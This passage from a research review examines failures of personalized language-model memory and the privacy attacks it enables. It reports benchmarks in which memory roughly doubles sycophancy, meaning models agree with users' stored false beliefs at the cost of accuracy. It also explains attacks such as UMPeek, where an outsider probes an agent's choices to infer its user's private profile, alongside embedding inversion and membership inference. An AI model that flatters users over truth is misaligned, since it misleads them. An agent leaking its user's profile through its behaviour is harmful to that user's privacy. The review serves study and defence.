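When a preference changes, a system also has to stop using the old version. Xiang and colleagues tested this with seven memory systems and two language models. A-Mem retrieved both the old and the new preference in almost 99% of cases, but Qwen3 8B answered only 24% of those correctly. When Mem0 retrieved only the new preference, the same model was right 53% of the time, compared with 26% when Mem0 retrieved both.

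This suggests that systems should delete replaced entries or mark them as outdated, although the cases where Mem0 found both versions may also have been harder. A better model needs less of this help. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 78% of the time when it could read the whole conversation and see the order of events, but only 57% of the time with Mem0.

An expiry date would remove some outdated entries without anybody having to notice that they are wrong. It suits temporary information, such as a holiday plan, better than lasting information, such as a nut allergy, so the system would have to judge how long each kind of information lasts. It would also delete correct entries, which the user would then have to repeat. Neither study tested expiry dates.

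### Repeating users' mistakes back to them

Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model agrees with a user at the expense of accuracy. Usually the model is agreeing with an opinion in the current message, but a model with memory can also be swayed by an opinion the user stated months ago, even if the current question doesn't mention it.

In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six language models with four memory systems on 200 cases designed to provoke such agreement. A judge scored each reply from 1 to 5, and scores of 3 or more counted as failures. On average, 19.3% of replies failed without memory and between 37.5% and 44.9% failed with it, depending on the system. Averaging the paper's detailed results gives slightly higher rates with memory, 39.8% to 45.1%, but the failure rate roughly doubled either way.

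| Model | Failures without memory, % | Failures with memory, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 30.5 | 76.5–90.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0 | 47.5–53.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.0 | 32.5–34.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.5 | 7.5–8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.0 | 35.5–43.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.5 | 37.0–42.0 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of memory system. GPT-5.1 failed at least three times as often with memory as without it, but still less often than any other model without memory. The judge was GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, and Zhang and colleagues don't report checking its scores against human scores for these cases.

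In *MemSyco-Bench*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of factual questions correctly without any history, 62% when it could read the earlier conversation, and 56% to 63% with the seven memory systems. Most of the decline therefore came from having the user's earlier remark in the prompt, not from how a memory system stored it.

Some of the benchmark's other tasks depend on debatable judgements. In one example, the AI should not rank a user's favourite laptop above one with better specifications. This is right if the user asked which laptop is faster, but liking a laptop's keyboard can be a good reason to recommend that laptop.

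### Instructions and filters

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be careful with memories. Xiang and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the model read the full conversation, the instruction improved results by 31.6% on questions where a memory conflicted with evidence. But it made results 13% to 21% worse on tasks where the model was supposed to use the memory. Averaged over all tasks, the instruction improved results by 5.2% when the model read the full conversation and made them slightly worse with each of the three memory systems tested.

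Asking the model "Are you sure?" made results worse, with average declines of 10% to 28%. The question adds no new evidence and doesn't suggest that the memory might be the problem. It may also look like disapproval from the user, which sycophantic models tend to avoid.

Another approach is to show the model a memory only when it applies. Most memory systems retrieve the memories whose embeddings are most similar to the request's. Zhang and colleagues insert a small neural network called MemGate at this point. For each request, it multiplies every entry of a memory's embedding by a number between 0 and 1, then ranks the memories again. It learns from 1,640 artificial examples to shrink the entries that make an inappropriate memory look similar to the request.

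In tests with GPT-4o mini on OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can also operate other software, MemGate reduced from 27.0% to 3.5% the share of cases in which a memory from one part of a user's life affected an unrelated task. Sycophancy fell only from 33.5% to 31.5%, still above the 25.0% without memory.

The difference makes sense because a filter can keep a note about Chloe's health out of a work email, where it doesn't belong. Her belief about the Great Wall is relevant to a question about the Great Wall, so a topic filter will not exclude it. The model has to use the note as information about Chloe, not about the wall, perhaps to explain why the claim is a common misconception.

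### True memories that should not matter

Many stored facts make replies worse even though they are true and don't concern a false belief. For example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm may ask for audio to fall asleep to. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) built the RPEval benchmark around such cases in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* For each pair of a preference and a request, the model classifies whether the preference should be ignored, play a supporting part, or determine the answer.

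When the preference should have been ignored, people ignored it 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5 7B 6%, although all of them were instructed in the prompt to judge whether each memory applied. When there were three to eight irrelevant preferences, people rejected every one in 75% of cases, while no model did so in more than 12%.

Feng and colleagues suggest that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. Four models are too few to establish this, and the smallest had the lowest score with a single preference. But the results show that a model can have a perfectly accurate profile of a user and still misjudge what the user wants.

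An irrelevant user profile can also change how a model interprets other people's emotions. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding. One question asks how Kevin feels when he is unexpectedly promoted. The user is not Kevin, so the answer should be the same for every user. The researchers removed questions whose answers people thought might depend on a person's background, then added user profiles to the system prompt. Each profile had one version with wealth and connections and another with financial and social obstacles.

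| Model | No profile, % correct | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |

Adding a profile significantly changed the accuracy of 11 models, and nearly all of these got worse. Several of the stronger models were also about 1 to 5 points less accurate for disadvantaged users. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B, this gap was much smaller than the loss from adding any profile. Qwen2.5 7B was more accurate for disadvantaged users. The test has only a few dozen questions, so a single changed answer moves a model's score on one run by two or three points.

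Fang and colleagues then trained two small models on 500 examples in which the preferred answer called the profile irrelevant and did not rely on it. In Gemma 2 2B, the advantage for better-off users went from 5.5 points to −2.3, meaning the model slightly favoured disadvantaged users after training. In Qwen3 1.7B, the advantage fell from 1.7 points to 0.4. Like the warnings about memory, the training had a side effect: both models became somewhat worse at following instructions.

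### Failures from a commercial assistant

Most of this evidence comes from fictional users. OpenClaw is a working assistant, but Zhang and colleagues filled its memory with benchmark material. For RPEval, Feng and colleagues also examined 100 failures from an unnamed large commercial assistant. They used these and 100 cases from their benchmark to define types of error, such as restricting a reply to the user's known tastes when general suggestions would also have been useful.

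Their remedy is to infer why the user phrased the request in a particular way. A language model lists possible intentions and, for each one, writes the request that somebody with that intention would have made. The closer this request is to the actual one, the more likely the intention. For example, someone who wanted sleep audio with a strong beat would probably have mentioned the beat. The method ranks the intentions by this closeness and by how plausible each is given the user's preferences, then picks the one with the lowest sum of ranks.

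Feng and colleagues say that this resolves about 80% of the failures from the commercial assistant. In their detailed results, the method handled 83% of individual preferences correctly and got every preference right in 73% of cases. But plain prompting already achieved 55% and 48% on the same cases, so the method accounts for only part of the improvement. Reminding the model to check whether memories were relevant lowered the share of fully correct cases to 13%, another sign that general warnings are unreliable.

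These cases confirm that irrelevant memories cause problems in a product that people use. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose only failures. Estimating a failure rate would require a random sample of conversations and, ideally, users who could say which of the system's beliefs about them were wrong.

### Errors in user embeddings and reward weights

All of these audits examined information stored or supplied as text. None measured how long an error lasts after it is planted in a user embedding or a set of reward weights, so any conclusions about those methods are inferred from how they work.

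The entrenchment loop should carry over almost unchanged. Suppose a linear reward model wrongly gives Chloe a low weight on thoroughness, so the system offers her only brief replies. If two of these are equally thorough, her choice between them contains no information about that weight. PReF partly remedies this by choosing its own questions, but only while it is still asking them.

The problem of invented details probably applies less directly to user vectors. A vector does not contain a made-up sentence about Chloe's flat, but with little data about her it stays close to the average of the training users, which can be just as wrong for an unusual person. Sycophancy could arise even without a record of what Chloe believes. If she tends to choose replies that agree with her, a reward model with a feature for agreement will learn to favour them.

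A text memory can hold both an old and a new preference, and the model may use the old one. An embedding that averages past exchanges, as LatentPersonal's does, would blend the two.

Remedies that work on individual entries are harder to apply to a vector, because no single number in it corresponds to "novice at statistics". A system could still record the vector's sources if the provider kept Chloe's original conversations, and she could then delete the misleading ones.

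## Privacy attacks on personalized systems

Keeping Chloe's original conversations would help trace an error in her vector, but would also leave more private material to misuse or steal. How much a system exposes depends on who has access to it. The provider sees whatever reaches its servers. A thief who copies a database sees what the provider stored, which may be only vectors. A shop or colleague who deals with Chloe's assistant sees only its replies and actions.

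*Attribute inference* means working out a fact about a person, such as age or occupation, from data that does not state it. *Embedding inversion* means reconstructing a text from the vector that a model computed from it. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) defines *membership inference* as an attacker's attempt to determine whether a specific record was in a model's training data. Membership can itself be a secret, for example if all the records come from patients of one clinic.

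### What people's own words reveal

Language models have made it easy to infer personal attributes from text. *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 correctly inferred Reddit users' personal attributes 84% of the time with its first guess and 95% within three guesses. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models can probably do at least as well. A provider that personalizes from past conversations holds plenty of similar text.

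People are poor at judging which personal attributes a language model can infer from text. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people in the United States short artificial comments, each of which allowed a language model to infer one of eight attributes. Participants rated how likely each attribute was to be inferable. On average they recognized 48% of the inferable attributes, while random answers would have recognized 40%. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). On a second score, which also gave credit for ruling out the other seven attributes, they averaged 0.58, while calling every attribute unlikely would have scored 0.5.

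The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28% of their rewrites succeeded, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. One commenter wrote that after turning 30, people respected "me driving them around more", which revealed that the commenter was a taxi driver. One participant changed the wording but still mentioned giving people rides, so readers could still infer the occupation. ChatGPT removed the driving altogether. People might try harder with their own secrets, but asking users to leave sensitive facts out of a profile is probably weak protection.

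Software can do some of this editing. *Stop Tracking Me!* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines anonymization with a short addition to the text that makes a language model refuse to guess the writer's personal attributes. This cut the accuracy of attribute inference from around 50% to below 5% on open models. Only the anonymization is available for closed models, because designing the addition requires the model's output probabilities. The method suits public posts better than personalization, where the user wants the provider's model to use some of the same clues.

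### Recovering text from vectors

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested whether an attacker can recover text from stored vectors, which many developers assume are private because people cannot read them. The attacker has obtained the vectors and can use the same embedding model as the victim. One neural network guesses the text behind a vector. The system embeds the guess, and a second network uses the difference between the two vectors to improve the guess, up to five times. The table shows the percentage of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

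| Embedding model | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| Mistral | 18.5 | 31.6 |
| OpenAI | 24.5 | 47.4 |

The texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, and many health questions follow a formula such as "What are the symptoms of...", which may make them easier to reconstruct. But an inexact reconstruction could still include the name of the disease, and Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often that happened. Their results matter for memory systems, which often store an embedding of each entry for search. If a system deletes an entry's text but keeps its embedding, the text may still be recoverable.

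A learned user vector is a different target for attack because it combines many exchanges into a few numbers. An attacker could hardly reconstruct a conversation from LatentPersonal's 16 numbers, but those numbers could still contain a sensitive fact. *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) cites earlier studies in which user embeddings from recommender systems leaked private attributes. Cho and Cheong's vectors also revealed personality traits.

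Beková and Alves tried to identify films and books from their exposed vectors. Their attacker embeds public titles or descriptions with the same model and looks for the closest match to each vector. The attack's score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct item, so always ranking it first gives 1 and always ranking it second gives 0.5. With 1,000 candidate films and one of the embedding models, the attack scored 0.91 using only titles, although the vectors were computed only from plot descriptions. Random guessing would score less than 0.01.

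Identifying films can lead to identifying people. An attacker who knows a few of Ben's ratings can look for the user whose ratings best match them, and then read the rest of that user's history. Rewriting the plot descriptions to remove names and other identifiers lowered the title attack's score to 0.15, but it also made the recommendations less accurate, and an attacker with independently written descriptions still scored 0.46.

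Keeping the embedding model secret offers some protection. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares published reconstruction attacks and finds that all of them need either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. Stolen vectors from a company's private user encoder would therefore be harder to attack than vectors from OpenAI's public service. Secrecy does not protect users from the company itself, which has both the encoder and the data.

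### Inferring a profile from an assistant's choices

A system's behavior can also reveal information about its user. Anyone who watches Ana's robot keep coffee away from her laptop learns that she wants the laptop protected, whether the robot stores this preference as a feature, a weight or a sentence.

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) turned this idea into an attack called UMPeek. The attacker is an outsider, such as a service provider, that the agent deals with on its user's behalf. The attacker sends ordinary requests and sees the agent's replies and actions. It has no access to the user's account or stored data, and it may not ask the agent to reveal its memory.

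UMPeek looks for choices the agent made that the request left open. Suppose the outsider asks for a restaurant recommendation and the agent lists only vegetarian places. The user may be vegetarian, or those restaurants may suit the occasion. If the agent also picks vegetarian food when it arranges catering, the user is more likely to be vegetarian. UMPeek accepts a claim about the user only if the agent's choices support it and none contradicts it.

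Li and colleagues scored the UMPeek attack by doubling the number of correct claims and dividing by the sum of claims made and facts to be found. If a memory holds four relevant facts and the attacker makes five claims, three of them correct, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. Across four benchmarks and three memory systems, UMPeek scored 0.619 with up to 16 follow-up requests. The best of seven other attacks scored 0.100.

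The study has no chance baseline, so it is unclear how many claims were right only because they described common preferences. Comparing variants of the attack partly makes up for this. On a smaller balanced sample, UMPeek scored 0.651, compared with 0.281 for a fixed list of about as many follow-ups and 0.153 for no follow-ups, so the choice of questions mattered a great deal. Scoring the claims against another user's facts would be a better control. Even with the full method, more than a third of the accepted claims were wrong, so an outsider could also form false beliefs about the user.

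The attack also worked on memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. With at most three requests, UMPeek scored 0.500 on average, compared with 0.180 for the best alternative, although their confidence intervals overlapped for Google. Li and colleagues used fictional users and tested 20 facts per service, after confirming that the service remembered each one. The scores therefore describe the risk to remembered facts, which may be a small share of what a user has said. OpenClaw, for example, had retained only 28 of 206 facts. But in all 25 cases tested on OpenClaw, the agent's first reply contained a choice that matched the remembered preference.

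The three research systems stored memories as text or as a graph of facts. Because UMPeek uses only visible behaviour, it should in principle also work on agents that use vectors, adapters or reward weights, but the study did not test any of these.

### Defences that watch the agent's replies

Li and colleagues tried three defences. PrivacyChecker checks whether a reply discloses information inappropriately. A theory-of-mind defence assesses how the other party could use the reply. Counterfactual control compares each choice with the one the agent would have made without personalization, and withholds choices once the differences add up to too much evidence about the user. Each cell gives UMPeek's score followed by the agent's score on its own task, so a good defence has a low first number and a high second one.

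| Benchmark | PrivacyChecker | Theory of mind | Counterfactual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem-v2 | 0.324 / 0.664 | 0.445 / 0.682 | 0.260 / 0.482 |
| PersonaLens | 0.503 / 0.273 | 0.631 / 0.236 | 0.172 / 0.155 |
| ETAPP | 0.421 / 0.118 | 0.454 / 0.390 | 0.280 / 0.356 |
| LoCoMo | 0.034 / 0.095 | 0.247 / 0.404 | 0.037 / 0.288 |

Counterfactual control gave the best protection on average, but it made the agent considerably less useful on the first two benchmarks. PrivacyChecker almost stopped the attack on LoCoMo, but the agent also failed at most of its task there. Nearly all the benefit of counterfactual control came from comparing choices with and without personalization, and keeping a running total of the evidence added little.

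Some conflict between personalization and privacy is unavoidable. If an agent behaves identically for every user, its behaviour reveals nothing about any of them, but it is no longer personalized. A system could reveal less by personalizing fully only for its owner. Chloe's assistant could use her diet when she asks for a recipe and ignore it when a stranger asks for restaurant tips, but it would still have to reveal her diet to a caterer.

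### Keeping the profile on the user's device

A provider can still see a profile that is hidden from outsiders. Salemi and Zamani (2026) argue in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* that sending the provider a disguised profile or a vector does not solve this problem. If the disguised version is informative enough to personalize replies, the provider can question a model that uses it and learn about the user from the answers.

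Their method, P3, keeps the profile on the user's device and divides the writing between two language models:

1. A large model on the server sees only the user's question and drafts the next ten tokens.
2. A small model on the device reads the relevant parts of the profile and checks each token. It accepts a token if its own probability for that token is at least 5% of its probability for the token it considers most likely.
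3. At the first token that fails, the device inserts its own favourite and discards the rest of the draft.
4. The device returns the text to the server, with details such as email addresses replaced by a placeholder, and the server continues from there.

If the device's model gives a drafted word a probability of 0.02 and its most likely word a probability of 0.5, the ratio is 4% and the device replaces the drafted word. In tests with Qwen2.5 models, the device generated only 9.2% of the tokens. A reply took 23.6 seconds on average, including 4.9 seconds on the device.

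To measure leakage, Salemi and Zamani had a language model guess one attribute, such as religion or occupation, for each of 200 users from five options. They also tested whether it could pick out a user's profile from five similar ones. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses.

| What the server sees | Attribute | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 20 | 20 |
| The question alone | 55 | 22.5 |
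| The exchange under P3 | 58.5 | 24 |
| The full profile | 100 | – |

Most of the leakage under P3 thus came from the questions themselves. Paraphrasing them made little difference, because the clues were in their meaning. The additional 3.5 percentage points amount to seven people out of 200, too few for a precise estimate of what P3 adds.

The test may also understate the risk. The attacker saw only the question and the finished reply, but a real server has its own draft to compare with the reply, which shows which words the device changed. The test also covered one exchange at a time, while a provider could combine clues from hundreds. UMPeek's results suggest that combining them could help considerably.

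P3's replies are also somewhat worse than those of a server that sees the user's profile. With Qwen2.5 models, P3's replies met 46.2% of users' personal criteria, compared with 49.2% when the server saw the profile and 42.4% for the server alone. P3 therefore reached 94% of the full-profile score, but only 56% of the improvement from sharing the profile. With Gemma 3 models, it achieved 43% of that improvement.

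A device could not safely send its model's internal activations instead of the text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies attacks that recover the text from these activations, which contain a separate vector for every token and so give an attacker more information than a single embedding.

### Adding noise

*Differential privacy* limits how much one record can affect a result. A randomized procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes $S$,

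$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)+\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, including a record can make an outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from this allowance. With $\varepsilon$ = 8, the factor is almost 3,000, so the formal guarantee is weak. Training achieves a given $\varepsilon$ by limiting each example's influence and adding noise.

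*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing adapters and vectors. It reports membership inference attacks on low-rank adapters and on *prefixes*, learned vectors that steer a language model. The table shows the chance that the attack ranks a training example above one that was not used, where guessing gives 0.5.

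| Training data | Method | No noise | $\varepsilon$ = 8 | $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the model's original data | Adapter | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Unlike the model's original data | Prefix | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Like the model's original data | Adapter | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Like the model's original data | Prefix | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

Without noise, the attack was nearly perfect. The test was demanding because the attacker could train a similar model on other data from the same source. At $\varepsilon$ = 8, a weaker attack that used only the original pretrained model did little better than guessing.

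These results apply only loosely to personalization. Marek and colleagues trained each adapter or prefix on a general dataset instead of one user's history, and their main model had only a billion parameters. They report that the prefix had 130 million parameters and the adapter one million, so the prefix is hardly comparable to a user vector of 16 numbers.

Differential privacy is also poorly suited to anything that belongs to one user. It can hide whether one message influenced Chloe's adapter. But hiding her whole history would require that almost any other history could have produced the same adapter, so the adapter would no longer be personal. The guarantee makes more sense for components that many users share. In *DP-FedLoRA* (2025), for example, devices train adapters on their own data and send noisy updates to a server, which combines them into a common adapter.

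*Profile-DP* (2026) applies the guarantee to a written profile. The user marks which facts the system may share, and the method adds randomness only to protect the rest. This makes the guarantee easier to understand, but given the results on inference from text, people may not realize which shared facts could be used to infer a withheld one.

### Storage and deletion

The table compares five ways of personalizing a language model. No study appears to have attacked all five using the same users' data, so the evidence does not support ranking them.

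| Approach | Stored data | Possible location | Deletion | Published attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History in the prompt | Original messages | Device, but a remote model receives the relevant parts | Message by message | Attribute inference from the text |
| Written profile | A short description | Device, but a remote model receives it | Fact by fact | Inference from behaviour, on similar text memories (Li and colleagues) |
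| User vector | Often tens to thousands of numbers | Device, but the computer running the model needs it | Whole vector; removing one fact means recomputing it | Attribute inference on recommender vectors; inversion only on text embeddings |
| Per-user adapter | Thousands to millions of weights | Device, if the model runs there | Whole adapter; removing one fact usually means retraining | Membership inference, on adapters trained on pooled data (Marek and colleagues) |
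| Reward weights | Often fewer than ten numbers | Device, if it ranks the replies | All weights; removing one answer means refitting | Apparently none |

Storing summaries instead of raw text makes it harder to extract secrets word for word. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which storing key facts instead of the raw history cut the exact extraction of planted secret strings by 64% to 76%, with almost no loss of useful information. But their own attack does not need the original wording, because it recovers the meaning of a memory.

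Smaller user representations leave less data to protect. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) replaces each user's adapter with a code of eight numbers, but notes that the codes and the user histories used to produce them still need safeguards.

Reward weights can reveal a user's preferences, even though no attacks on them have been published. If one of the shared rewards measures brevity, anyone who knows this can read a user's preference for brevity directly from their weight. An observer could also estimate the weights from the user's choices, since the system learned them that way. PReF needed only 15 answers from each volunteer to learn their weights.

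Reward weights may have a privacy advantage that researchers could test, because they could stay on the user's device. A server could write several replies and send them to Chloe's device with their scores on the shared rewards. The device would need only a few multiplications to choose one, and the server would never receive her weights. Her next message might still reveal to the server which reply she saw.

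Deleting a vector or an adapter is simple, but copies of the information may remain elsewhere. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a privacy guarantee for a model's parameters is insufficient if its logs, cache or memory remain exposed. The provider may also have trained the shared components on Chloe's conversations. Deleting her 16 numbers would not change those components, and removing her influence from them could require retraining them without her data.
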